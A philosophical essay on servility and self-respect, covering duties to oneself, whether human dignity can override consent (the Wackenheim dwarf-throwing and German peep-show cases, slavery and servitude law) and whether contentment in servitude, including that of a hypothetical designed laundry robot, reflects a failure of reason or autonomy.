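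Garnett has a different criticism, which does apply to the anti-feminist. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat another person's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are. He argues that someone can choose a deferential life with full autonomy, but that the life itself will contain less autonomy and partly cut her off from the good of being its author. This may give her a reason to choose differently, but a person can miss an important good without wronging herself, as someone who never learns to read music does.

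### The monk under a vow of obedience

A monk who has vowed obedience wears what his abbot tells him to and moves to another monastery when he is sent. He may have given up more choices than the wife has. If we filmed both for a year, we might not be able to tell which was servile, or whether either was.

The monk and the Deferential Wife would usually explain their obedience differently. The monk thinks his will was his to give, and he gives it to become holy, an end he has made his own. He doesn't think the abbot's soul is worth more than his. The Deferential Wife doesn't think she is giving anything, because she believes her wishes never had an equal claim.

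The institution can also remind the monk of his standing. The sixth-century *Rule of Saint Benedict*, which many monasteries still follow, requires the abbot to hear the whole community, including its youngest members, before he decides anything important. It also allows a monk to explain why he can't do an impossible task, although he must try if the abbot insists. But these safeguards don't determine whether someone is servile. A man who enters the monastery because he thinks he is worthless and deserves to be ordered about would be servile even under an excellent abbot. A wife who privately vows to follow her husband's wishes, knowing she could have asked for the opposite arrangement, need not be servile, even without such safeguards.

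We can test whether any of these people is servile by asking whether they think they could rightly have refused, and whether they would mind if the person they obey came to believe that they couldn't. The good monk would answer yes to both. Kant might still disapprove of the monk's kneeling, but only if we read Kant's list of examples more strictly than his reason for it warrants. On Garnett's view, by contrast, the monk may have suffered much the same loss of autonomy as the wife, if he treats the abbot's desires as reasons whatever they are. That is a good reason not to treat a loss of autonomy as the mark of servility.

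The willing servant can resemble either of them. She is like the monk if she loves the work or her master, and thinks herself his equal. We can't tell from her wish to serve which one she resembles.

### The paradox of duties to oneself

Suppose the wife is servile. To say that she *wrongs herself*, we need a duty that she owes to herself, and the American philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that nobody can have one. He relied on three premises:

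1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

Now let A and B both be the wife. If she owes herself a duty not to be servile, she has a right against herself, so she can release herself from the duty. The third premise rules out such a release, so she never had the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* notes that Kant stated the same problem at 6:417. Thomas Hobbes had too, arguing in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign who can repeal the laws at will isn't bound by them.

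A duty can concern oneself but be owed to others, so pointing to such duties doesn't show that servility wrongs the servile person. In *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended*, Timmermann (2006) gives the example of a pilot who has a duty to stay sober but owes it to other people. Similarly, if the wife's only duty were to set her daughters a good example, her servility would wrong them rather than herself.

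Kant replies that the self that imposes the duty and the self that is under it are the same human being considered in two ways. I owe the duty to the humanity in my own person, and my everyday self, with its likes and fears, has no authority to waive it. Many later Kantians make this point by distinguishing duties that others can enforce, such as repaying a debt, from duties to care about something for the right reasons. I can release you from a debt, but not from the duty to care about your neighbours, because they matter whatever I say. The same would apply to the duty to care about one's own standing.

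This suits servility well, since Hill and Kant both treat it as a matter of attitude. However, Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, thinks it concedes most of Singer's position. A requirement that nobody can demand or enforce looks to him more like moral advice than a duty. And if one part of a person owes something to another part, no whole person owes anything to herself. Hill seems willing to accept some of this. He says the idea that someone could literally violate her own rights is absurd, and suspects that the classic defenders of duties to oneself meant something else. His argument can show that the wife ought not to be servile, but not that her rights have been violated.

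Muñoz himself rejects Singer's third premise. He borrows a reply to Hobbes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, that a sovereign who can repeal a law is still bound by it until he does. In logical notation, where ◊p means that p is permissible, Hobbes's thought becomes

◊◊p → ◊p

or, in words, whatever it is permissible to make permissible is permissible already. Muñoz gives a counterexample. I may ask my neighbour Carol whether I can ride her bike, and if she agrees, I may ride it. But if I haven't asked, I may not ride it, even though I was free to ask. Similarly, I can be under a duty to myself until I release myself from it.

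That saves duties to oneself from contradiction, but Muñoz accepts that it also makes them weak. He holds that a reason against doing something can't depend for its force on my not doing it. If deciding to harm myself amounts to consenting, and my consent waives the duty, then the duty gives me no reason against the harm. A duty that someone can waive just by deciding to be servile therefore gives critics of servility little support.

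### Duties that are harder to waive

The critic can answer that deciding to do something doesn't always release a person from a duty. Between two people, consent waives a right only if it is informed, voluntary and competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that anyone who thinks we have the same rights against ourselves should accept the same conditions for waiving them. It cites the philosopher Kanygina's example of Linda, a diabetic who carelessly tells herself that a piece or two of cake can't hurt. Linda knows the risks and later feels guilty, and her guilt seems appropriate, so she apparently hadn't released herself from the duty.

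This gives almost the verdicts Hill wanted in his cases. The Uncle Tom, the Self-Deprecator and the wife can't knowingly waive a claim they don't know they have, so they remain under the duty. The anti-feminist, who has thought it through, can release herself. But then people can release themselves from the duty as soon as they understand their standing, so its main practical use would be to make them find out what that standing is.

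Muñoz also thinks some duties may be too important to waive, at least for trivial reasons. If I kill or torture you for fun, I wrong you even if you agreed. He asks why, if I can have unwaivable duties to you, I can't also have them to myself. He admits he has no theory of why some duties can't be waived, but Hill's minimum of respect is a plausible candidate for such a duty. If other people may not treat me as their inferior even with my consent, it would be strange if I could treat myself that way without fault. A duty based on this would bind the anti-feminist as well as the wife, but it would forbid her only from regarding herself as a lesser being, not from serving.

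Paul Schofield offers another explanation of why a person can't release herself. He argues that I can owe a duty to my later self, and that I can't waive it now because I don't yet occupy that later point of view. Baehni (2023) considers him the first to offer a compelling way out of Singer's objection. His view applies to the signer, whose discontented later self could fairly object to suffering for what she signed earlier. Muñoz objects that the view would also forbid a patient to have her wisdom teeth out, because she can't yet consent on behalf of her groggy later self. To avoid this, Schofield would need to allow that benefits to a person's life as a whole can justify some bad days within it. His view also condemns only risky commitments, not secure servility, because a servant who stays contented has no discontented later self to object.

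### Accepting someone's deference

Hill worried that if servile people sacrifice only their own interests, we have no right to complain. But a servile person usually defers to someone, and we can ask whether that person does wrong by accepting the deference. Suppose a husband gets a job in another city, and his wife packs because she thinks she has no say. Her agreement doesn't release him from his duty to give her a say, just as a customer who misreads a price hasn't agreed to be overcharged. He may be innocent if he shares her mistake, but once he knows better, he is taking advantage of it.

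Muñoz's discussion of accommodating people makes the husband's position look better than it should. He says that I may have a duty to stay off your land, but if I know you would gladly invite me in, the duty only gives me a reason to ask first. Applied to a wife who agrees to everything, this seems to leave her husband almost no reason to restrain himself. But if her agreement has to be informed, he has to ask and make sure she knows she can refuse, which may take more than one conversation after twenty years of marriage.

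Kant's remark about the worm doesn't excuse whoever does the trampling. He says only that the worm can't complain, and it doesn't follow that the other person did nothing wrong. At 6:463 he says that we can't deny all respect even to a vicious man, though he has made himself unworthy of it. Kant also criticizes a lord who looks after his serf according to the lord's own idea of the serf's happiness. He asks whether even the greatest care could count as beneficence when the lord has deprived the serf of his freedom, and he calls surrendering oneself to a master's kindness on such terms the greatest throwing away of one's humanity.

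Bystanders may also have some responsibility. Vasanthakumar (2023), in *Other Regarding Aspects of the Duty of Self Respect*, recalls a scene from the American writer David Foster Wallace in which carnival workers strap his companion into a ride and laugh at her. Wallace only cleared his throat twice, and Vasanthakumar suggests that this might not be enough. A friend can at least ask a devoted wife what *she* thinks of the new city, though it would be officious to lecture every such wife about her rights.

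None of this makes it wrong to accept service from someone who knows she is an equal. Stevens, the butler in *The Remains of the Day*, proudly polishes silver for Lord Darlington, and nobody wrongs him by eating with it. One evening a guest questions him about the gold standard and foreign policy to show the other gentlemen that ordinary people aren't fit to vote. Stevens replies each time that he is unable to be of assistance, and when Lord Darlington apologises the next day, he makes light of it. If Hill is right that consent can't waive some forms of respect, the guest wronged Stevens even though Stevens made light of it.

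## Why human dignity may override consent

Some courts have limited consent further than Hill does, letting the authorities stop a willing person from taking part in something degrading on the ground that it offends human dignity. By their reasoning, even a servant who knows all her rights and enjoys her work might have no power to permit some kinds of treatment.

It may seem puzzling that someone could suffer a wrong when nothing bad happens to him and nobody objects. Suppose a nurse puts a paper hat on an unconscious patient and does an impression of him for her colleagues. He comes to no harm and never finds out, but most people would say that she wronged him, because she treated a person as a toy. A dignity argument against consent extends this thought:

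1. Every human being has a standing that others must respect, whatever anyone happens to want or feel.
2. Some ways of treating a person deny that standing because of what they mean, even if they do no damage.
3. The person on the receiving end has no authority to permit such treatment.
4. So the treatment is wrong even if he agrees to it and enjoys it.

The nurse's behaviour illustrates only the first two steps, since her patient never agreed to it. If he had asked her beforehand to do it to cheer up the ward, the joke would have been his own. Consent might therefore undermine the argument either by making degrading treatment permissible, which the third step denies, or by changing what the treatment means so that it is no longer degrading.

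### Ground or limit, worth or rank

Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword's *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001) distinguishes dignity as empowerment from dignity as constraint. Dignity as empowerment grounds a person's right to run her own life, so a would-be servant can appeal to it against a state that forbids her to serve. Dignity as constraint limits what people may choose, even for themselves, so the state can appeal to it to justify forbidding her.

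Philosophers also disagree about what dignity is. Kantians regard it as an inner worth that has no price. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), treats it as a rank. Dignity once belonged to particular offices and titles, such as a bishop's or a duke's, and Waldron argues that modern societies have given everyone a high standing that only a few used to have.

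Nobody can lose dignity in the sense of inner worth, so a man who lets people humiliate him has as much of it afterwards as before. If something has gone wrong, it is that they failed to respect that worth. Dignity in the sense of rank depends more on how people treat one another. If a town held yearly auctions of willing servants, neighbours might gradually stop treating the servants as equals, which would lower their rank. A critic who argues from rank can therefore identify something that a degrading practice damages. The argument also gives everyone else of that rank a reason to object.

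### Dwarf-throwing at Morsang-sur-Orge

In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began appearing in shows where discotheque customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of these shows. An administrative court in Versailles annulled the ban because nothing about the town suggested that the show would cause a disturbance. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, restored the ban in *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995).

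French mayors may act to protect public order, which traditionally meant safety, quiet and public health. The Conseil d'État held that public order also includes respect for human dignity, so a mayor may ban a degrading show even if it is unlikely to cause a disturbance. The judges found the show in this case degrading because it used a disabled man as a projectile and presented him to the audience as disabled. His protective equipment, willing participation and pay made no difference. The town's programme for talks on human dignity, held for the ruling's thirtieth anniversary, describes the ruling as the first to make dignity part of public order (Morsang-sur-Orge, 2025).

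The judgment doesn't explain why Wackenheim's consent failed to count. Frydman (1995) offers an explanation in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, the opinion the judges heard before they decided. Patrick Frydman was the government commissioner, who despite the title is an independent member of the court, so the judges didn't necessarily share his reasons. He thought the show reduced a person to an object, and he stressed that the throwers were customers, not trained performers. Many were more or less drunk, and they picked Wackenheim up by a handle like a suitcase. The audience also came specifically to see a man with dwarfism, which Frydman thought played on a feeling that some people are second-rank human beings.

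Frydman gave several reasons for setting consent aside, some better than others. He noted that French courts punish violence even when the victim deliberately submitted to it. But the law also lets people agree to surgery and boxing matches, so we need to know why throwing someone is more like a beating than a boxing match. He also noted that the state already protects people from themselves by making them wear seat belts and helmets. But those rules prevent injuries, and Frydman himself thought the safety case against the show was weak, since Wackenheim had proper padding and the French record for a throw was 3.30 metres.

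He argued that dignity must stay outside commerce, so Wackenheim's wage made matters worse. This recalls Kant's contrast between dignity and price. Payment can change what an act means, and here the customers were buying the use of a man's body as a plaything. But the argument implies that Wackenheim would have had a better case if the company had paid him nothing, which is strange.

Frydman's best argument concerned harm to other people. If consent were enough, he said, one man's gain would outweigh the humiliation of a whole community. The national association of people of small stature had publicly condemned the shows, and so had the actress Mimie Mathy, who has dwarfism. If drunken customers learn to see people with dwarfism as funny objects, Mathy may have to put up with the results, and Wackenheim can't consent on her behalf. This is a good reason for a ban, but it would hold even if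 Wackenheim could waive his own claims, and it doesn't apply when nobody else is affected.

### Wackenheim's claim that the ban injured his dignity

Wackenheim thought the ban was the insult, not the show. As Frydman reports his side, he had been lonely and out of work before the company hired him. The job gave him 20,000 francs a month, a troupe to belong to and, for the first time, real ambitions. He could also point out that the interior minister, whose circular had encouraged mayors to ban the shows, could not offer him another job because the police had a minimum height. Frydman called this argument morally embarrassing but held that respect for dignity can't vary with each person's view of it.

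After losing in France, Wackenheim took his complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee. According to the Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), he argued that there was no work for dwarves in France and that his job did not offend human dignity, "since dignity consists in having a job". France also appealed to his dignity, replying that the ban acknowledged his right to respect as a human being and made sure that others respected it.

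The UN Human Rights Committee found no violation, but it rejected most of his claims without considering their merits. For example, it would not consider his claim to a right to private life, because he had never raised it in the French courts. It did examine whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism, and decided that it didn't, because they were the only people whom customers could throw. It added that the ban was necessary to protect public order, and that the considerations of dignity were compatible with the aims of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty it supervises.

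The Committee's answer on discrimination is weak. The ban affects only people with dwarfism because only they can do the job, but that does not explain why the state should protect them from their own choice while letting other performers risk their dignity. The Committee accepted that the state had not banned other activities that might be banned on similar grounds, but it thought that this alone did not make the ban discriminatory.

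*“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* reads the Wackenheim case as a conflict between dignity-based and agency-based views of human rights. That fits the courts' reasoning, but Wackenheim also spoke of dignity, in the sense that Beyleveld and Brownsword call empowerment.

### The German peep show

Germany's Federal Administrative Court had already used dignity as a limit in 1981, when it held that the authorities could not license a peep show. Customers in closed booths put coins into a slot to watch a naked woman. The judges objected to the way this business treated the woman as a thing, not to nakedness or striptease as such. The customer bought a view of her as if from a vending machine, and she couldn't see him.

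*Würde, Freiheit, Gleichheit* (Harrer and Valentiner 2024) quotes the court's answer to the point that the women had chosen the work. The judges held that human dignity is an objective value that is not at anyone's disposal, and that no individual can effectively waive respect for it. This is the plainest form of the dignity argument's third step, and it does not depend on any community being humiliated. Critics were already calling it paternalistic in the 1980s.

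Frydman would probably have decided the German case the other way. He wanted courts to interpret "affront to dignity" narrowly, and he thought erotic and even pornographic shows fell outside it, however indelicate. So two legal systems that both use dignity as a limit seem to disagree about where the limit falls. They may simply be applying a difficult idea to different facts, but that gives little guidance to someone who wants to know whether she may become a live-in servant.

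German law has since moved towards the other conception. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on assisted suicide, and Harrer and Valentiner quote its statement that dignity is the ground of a person's self-determination, not its limit. The judges held that the person's own will is decisive, and that other people may not measure it against general values or ideas of what is objectively reasonable. Although the ruling concerned dying, it is hard to see how both this statement and the one about peep shows could be correct. The change began earlier, in cases about sex work. *Sittenwidrigkeit der nackten Bürgerin?* discusses a case in which a Berlin court refused to treat prostitution as contrary to good morals. The case concerned a café where the prostitutes decided for themselves whether, when and how to work.

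Harrer and Valentiner think sex work is compatible with dignity only as far as the worker keeps the right to decide about herself by her own standards. Whether she can use that right depends on her money, her alternatives and the people around her, so they don't treat all consent as decisive. But they warn against setting the standard of autonomy so high that the law excludes the people it is supposed to protect. The same approach would let a woman with savings and friends become a servant if she wished, but would give her less freedom to sign away the right to stop, because she would then no longer be deciding by her own standards.

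### Agreeing to serve without a right to stop

The principle behind the French ruling is directly connected to servitude. Frydman cites a 1994 decision in which the French Constitutional Council gave constitutional force to protecting human dignity against every form of enslavement and degradation. The main treaties on slavery, however, prohibit particular conditions rather than leaving judges to work out what dignity requires.

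Under the Slavery Convention of 1926, slavery is the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership. The definition doesn't mention consent. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* reads the convention as treating slavery as a kind of compulsory labour, but this is doubtful because Article 5 distinguishes the two, treating compulsory labour as something that might develop into conditions like slavery. If someone owned a contented man and could sell him, the man would fit the definition however he came to be owned. A supplementary convention of 1956 is clearer about agreements. It counts a tenant as a serf if he must live and work on another person's land and can't change his status, even if he is bound by agreement.

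The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention, by contrast, defines work as forced only if someone exacts it under threat of a penalty and the worker has not offered himself voluntarily. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* points out that poor people often agree to terrible work because the alternative is destitution, so a law that requires victims to be unwilling may deny them the help it gives to victims of slavery.

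Article 8 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids slavery and servitude in separate clauses, and the drafters considered limiting the servitude clause to "involuntary" servitude. Supporters of the word wanted to keep the ban from covering ordinary contracts between competent adults. Opponents replied that servitude should be unlawful whether or not it was involuntary, and that nobody should be able to contract himself into bondage. The drafters left the word out, so a person's consent to servitude doesn't make it lawful under Article 8.

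But the drafters didn't mean to outlaw every life of service, and both sides in that debate accepted ordinary employment. "Servitude" has a narrower meaning in human rights law than in the philosophical debate. *Siliadin v. France* (2005) concerned a Togolese girl who had come to Paris at fifteen. A couple there had her do housework and look after children for about fifteen hours a day, seven days a week, without pay. She had no papers and was afraid of the police. The European Court of Human Rights found that this was servitude, which it described as an obligation to provide services that someone imposes by coercion. It did not call it slavery, because the couple had not exercised a genuine right of legal ownership over her.

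If servitude requires coercion, a servant who is glad to work and free to leave is not in servitude. The drafters' decision still has a point, since a person may enter an arrangement willingly and face coercion when she tries to leave it.

The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution bans "involuntary" servitude, but American courts have reached a similar result by asking what happens when a worker wants to stop. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), Alonzo Bailey, a black farm worker, had agreed to work for a year at $12 a month and taken $15 in advance. He left after little more than a month. Alabama law presumed that a worker who quit without repaying such an advance had meant to defraud his employer, which was a crime, and did not let him testify about what he had intended. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it let employers use the threat of prison to hold people to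 their work. Although Bailey had freely agreed to the job, work he did under that threat would not have been voluntary.

In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the US Supreme Court overturned a Florida conviction over a $5 advance. Justice Robert Jackson argued that a worker's main defence against harsh treatment is the right to change employers. If the master can compel work and the worker can't quit, the master has no reason to improve conditions. This argument is about power rather than dignity. The right to quit protects even workers who never leave, because a master who knows they could has a reason to treat them well.

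The right to quit has limits. A worker who leaves may still have to repay an advance or pay compensation for breaking the contract. In 1897 the Supreme Court also allowed the authorities to return deserting merchant sailors to their ships, an exception much like the one for soldiers. Still, the main rule fits the cases of servitude well. The lifelong gardener may garden until she dies, and the signer may serve for as long as she likes, but no court will imprison either for stopping.

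### Whether dignity adds anything to autonomy

The right to quit can be defended without mentioning dignity, and the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin thinks the same is true of everything worth defending in the idea of dignity. In *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003), she argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or vague restatements of other principles, namely respect for persons or for their autonomy.

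This can't fully explain how judges use the word "dignity", since the Conseil d'État was hardly respecting Wackenheim's autonomy when it overrode his choice. But Macklin can still object that dignity adds nothing to respect for autonomy when it supports a person's choices, and that when it opposes them, its defenders need a further reason beyond repeating the word. The German judges of 1981 were open to this criticism because they asserted that nobody can waive respect for dignity but gave little argument for it.

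Michael Rosen, a philosopher who isn't hostile to dignity in general, raises a different worry in *Dignity* (2012). If authorities may override consent for the sake of dignity, they can use that power to enforce their own ideas of decent behaviour. Wackenheim's lawyer had made the same complaint, asking the UN Human Rights Committee whether mayors were now to be censors of public morality.

French legal history gives this worry some support. Frydman cites a 1924 ruling in which the Conseil d'État let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene". He also observes that a century earlier people were more shocked by erotic shows than by the display of people with unusual bodies at fairs, and that the reverse is now true. To defend the mayor's powers, he relies on a legal scholar of the 1930s who thought the police could protect the minimum of moral ideas that the average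 person accepts at a given time. This makes dignity depend on average opinion, which offers little reassurance to people whose way of life the average person finds repulsive.

Frydman answered that the idea is narrow if we take the words seriously, and that judges would keep it narrow. The German peep-show case suggests otherwise. One could instead leave such bans to elected legislatures. That would make them more democratic, but a majority can be as moralistic as a judge. Grupp and Stelkens (2026) make a related argument for deferring to legislatures in *Peepshow (Lösungsvorschlag)*, a model answer for German law students about an imaginary peep-show owner. They argue that judges shouldn't remove an occupation from constitutional protection just because they think it harms society, since deciding which occupations to ban is the legislature's task.

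Wackenheim complained that by taking away his choice, the state took away what gave him dignity. This is a serious objection to treating adults as incompetent, and neither France nor the Committee really answered it. But it doesn't show that every choice gives dignity to the person who makes it. If a tenant is offered lower rent for crawling to the door whenever his landlord visits, he may be sensible to accept. We can respect his decision and still think the landlord should never have made the offer. A ban on such offers could apply only to the landlord. The order in Morsang-sur-Orge similarly stopped the show without punishing Wackenheim, though he still lost his livelihood.

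### A status held in common

Anyone who argues that dignity limits consent has to explain why a person can't waive his own dignity. Waldron's idea of dignity as a rank suggests an answer. Dignity may be a status that people hold in common, so no individual can give up his share.

A voter may not sell her vote, even to a buyer who would cast it as she would. She has it as one citizen among equals, and citizens wouldn't stay equal for long if rich people could buy other people's votes. The right to quit a job is similar. If workers could sign it away, employers would soon ask everyone to do so, and those who wanted to keep it would have trouble finding work.

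This partly answers Macklin's objection, because it gives a reason for overriding consent that doesn't reduce to the autonomy of the person who consents. It also reduces the danger of moralism, because the authorities have to show how a practice lowers people's standing and can't use their own disgust as evidence. It fits the dwarf-throwing case better than the peep show, unless the peep show lowered the standing of women in general, which is at least arguable.

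A voter can't sell her right to vote, but she may choose never to use it. By the same reasoning, a servant can't sell her equal standing or her right to leave, but she may serve for forty years without insisting on either.

Suppose a woman lives with an old friend in a remote house. She cooks what he likes, spends her days as he asks and is happy. She may leave whenever she wants, he regards her as his equal, and hardly anyone knows how they live. The arrangement lacks almost everything that made dwarf-throwing objectionable. There is no crowd, no contempt and no group of people whom it marks out as inferior. It is hard to see how her service could lower the standing of servants or women elsewhere.

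Small changes to the story would give grounds for objection, though to something other than her willing service. If he could have the police bring her back, the state would be helping to treat her as someone who belongs to him, and every citizen would have a reason to object. If nearly all such servants came from one ethnic group, their service might teach everyone else to expect obedience from that group, even if each servant was content. If he showed her off to guests as a creature who lives to obey, he would be denying her equality, as Lord Darlington's guest did with Stevens.

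A defender of dignity could insist that one adult's ongoing direction of another denies their equality in itself, even if both are happy with the arrangement. The remote household would then be wrong even though it harms nobody and no outsider knows about it. An abbot would also be wrong to tell a monk which monastery to live in, unless their shared religious purpose justifies it. But the woman and her friend might have a shared purpose too.

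## Whether contentment in servitude shows a failure of reason

The woman in the remote house is happy to live as her friend asks. Someone who finds nothing wrong with how he treats her may still suspect that something is wrong with *her*, since most people would hate to live that way. The suspicion comes from a short argument:

1. A fully rational agent wants to be free.
2. This servant doesn't want to be free.
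3. So she isn't fully rational.

The argument is valid, and we can imagine a servant for whom the second premise is true, so the argument's soundness depends on the first. That premise could mean that reason requires everyone to want freedom. Korsgaard and Gewirth come closest to showing this, but their arguments allow an agent to serve for as long as she agrees to it.

The premise could instead be a generalisation. If people who reason well nearly always want freedom, contentment in servitude might be a symptom of bad reasoning, much as feeling no pain from a deep burn is a symptom of nerve damage. How strongly it indicates bad reasoning depends on where the contentment came from. If parents in some town beat girls who complain about going into service, its contented servants probably include many who have stopped thinking about alternatives. The laundry robot's contentment is much weaker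 evidence. Its maker would have given it the wish to do laundry whether it reasoned well or badly, so the wish isn't evidence either way.

### What the servant might have got wrong

Suppose a fifty-year-old housekeeper has lived with the same retired judge since she was twenty. He decides where they live, what she does each day and when she takes her holidays. Her mother was a housekeeper too, and when she left school the other jobs in town went to boys. She knows she may leave but has never wanted to. Someone who calls her contentment irrational might have any of four defects in mind.

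A housekeeper may be content to serve a judge because, like Hill's Deferential Wife, she is mistaken about her own worth and thinks a judge's wishes count for more than a housekeeper's. Her contentment then shows a failure of reason, because it rests on a mistake that better reasoning or information could correct, even if she isn't to blame for it.

A contented servant may have an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting her wants to the few options she had. She would then think independence is overrated because she couldn't get it, which is no reason to believe that it is.

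Or she may be unable to respond to reasons for independence. Suppose the judge starts to drink and shout at her, and her sister offers her a share in a guest house. If she weighs the offer and stays out of affection, she has responded to it, even if we would have chosen differently. But if nothing the judge did could make her consider leaving, her ability to weigh reasons is impaired.

Finally, she may just lack a desire that most people have. She knows she is the judge's equal, she has had other work open to her for years, and she listened to her sister with interest, but she has no desire to run her own life. It is hard to say what she has got wrong. Some people have no wish for children or no interest in music, and we may think they are missing something without finding a mistake in their reasoning. A critic who calls the missing desire a failure of reason has to assume that reason requires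 that desire, which is what the critic set out to prove.

The woman humming over the silver would look the same from outside in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, we would have to know what she would think and do if her circumstances or information changed.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster explains adaptive preferences with the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. He uses it to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them. Similarly, a master who had kept a woman in service since her childhood couldn't justify this by pointing out that she wants nothing else.

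According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster thinks the fox in the sour grapes fable gives up his desire unconsciously, to avoid the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that a preference can't be faulty just because it formed unconsciously, since we form most of our preferences without noticing. For example, a hungry person doesn't decide to become hungry, but there is nothing wrong with their desire for dinner.

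Colburn suggests instead that the real explanation for an adaptive preference must stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he realises he believes it only because they are out of reach. Colburn compares him to people in a cinema who want ice cream because the management flashed pictures of it on the screen too briefly for them to notice. If they find out, they may still want ice cream, but they will need another reason, such as liking the taste.

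This also separates the fox from people who adjust their wants on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. A woman who loses her hearing may take up painting because she can no longer enjoy concerts. Like the fox, she has fitted her wants to her options, but she knows she has done so.

We could try Colburn's test on the housekeeper by telling her that she would probably have loved working at the post office if it had hired girls. She might agree and say that she loves keeping house anyway, in which case her contentment didn't require hiding this from her. But if the thought makes her whole life seem second best, she was content partly because it hadn't occurred to her.

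Some people accept bad conditions without deciding, as the fox does, that what they can't have is undesirable. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with an abusive husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women had to put up with. Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences includes those that come from lifelong habit, so a person can have one without ever having wanted something better and given it up.

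The wider account makes it harder to tell which adaptations are bad. A child who gives up her dream of singing opera after hearing a recording of herself has also adapted to her limits, but there is nothing wrong with that. To explain why Vasanti's case is worse, Nussbaum needs a view about what everyone should have, such as physical safety. That seems reasonable, but it places the fault in Vasanti's circumstances rather than in her reasoning.

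The philosopher Serene Khader goes further in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, by denying that adaptive preferences have to be unconscious or irrational. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we think the person might change after examining it and experiencing something better.

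One of Khader's examples is a woman who risks catching HIV from her husband because she might lose his income and her physical safety if she refused unprotected sex. She cares about her health, but she has terrible options and chooses sensibly among them. Khader warns outsiders against mistaking such a choice for what a person would want if she had better options, and against mistaking an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

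The reviewer thinks Khader relies too much on what it would be useful or respectful to tell people. It may be true that a woman's preferences aren't really her own, even if telling her so is insulting. This is a fair criticism of Khader's argument about autonomy, but it doesn't show that the woman is irrational, because she may have chosen sensibly among terrible options. So an adaptive preference shows a failure of reason if it works as the fox's does, but not necessarily in the wider senses that Nussbaum and Khader give the term.

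### A mind that had nothing to adjust

The laundry robot's love of laundry can't be an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. Such a preference forms when someone gets rid of a frustrated desire, as the fox did by deciding that the grapes he wanted were sour. The robot never wanted anything that its work prevents, so it had no such desire to get rid of.

It probably isn't one in Colburn's sense either. The robot could read its own design documents, learn why it loves clean sheets and go on loving them, just as people who learn why evolution gave them a taste for sugar still enjoy cake. Colburn's objection would apply only if the maker had relied on a secret, for example by making the robot falsely believe that robots that leave the house stop working. The robot's contentment might then disappear if it found out the truth.

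Nussbaum's version comes closer to fitting the robot, because it doesn't require an earlier desire. But Vasanti feels pain, and accepting the abuse doesn't lessen it. We would need to know what the robot suffers or lacks. Khader's definition raises the same question about flourishing, and it also requires that the preference could change. If the maker fixes the robot's wish to serve so that neither argument nor experience could alter it, the wish isn't adaptive by her definition.

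It may seem perverse that a maker can avoid the charge by making servility permanent. One could reply that the maker adapted the robot's wants in advance to the only life it would have. That may be a good objection to the maker's conduct, but it doesn't show that the robot reasons badly.

### Whether her contentment is her own

Even if the housekeeper reasons well, we can ask whether she has personal autonomy, that is, whether her wish to serve is her own. The least demanding test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Uma Narayan's, which counts a normal adult's choice as autonomous if she has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her. The housekeeper easily passes this test. Many feminist philosophers want a stricter one because oppression can shape what people want without coercing or impairing them.

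Procedural theorists judge a desire by how the person reflects on it or came to have it, whatever the desire is for. Substantive theorists also consider what she wants, how she regards herself or what power she has. The five philosophers in the table don't all agree about the housekeeper.

| Test | What decides the matter | Is the housekeeper autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she identifies wholeheartedly with her wish to serve | Yes |
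| Christman | Whether she would reject the wish if she understood how she came to have it | Yes, unless her history would turn her against it |
| Westlund | Whether she is ready to answer for it when others challenge her | Yes, if she can defend her life in her own terms |
| Stoljar | Whether the wish depends on an oppressive norm | No, if she serves because she thinks service is a woman's place |
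| Oshana | Whether she actually runs her own life | No |

Harry Frankfurt's test depends on how a person's desires fit together now. The housekeeper wants to serve and is glad that she does. Marilyn Friedman's objection, which Colburn reports, concerns a wife brought up to obey, who doesn't want to wash the dishes but also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. Tests of this kind favour her wish to be obedient because it is a desire about her other desires, but the urge to leave the dishes may be more truly hers. If the same upbringing had removed even that urge, there would be no conflict under Frankfurt's test.

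Frankfurt's example of a willing addict, from a 1971 essay, fits the laundry robot. The addict is delighted with his addiction, but he would crave the drug even if he hated it. Frankfurt says that the addict takes the drug of his own free will, although his will isn't free. The robot may likewise endorse its love of laundry, but if its maker fixed that love in place, the robot would have it even without endorsing it.

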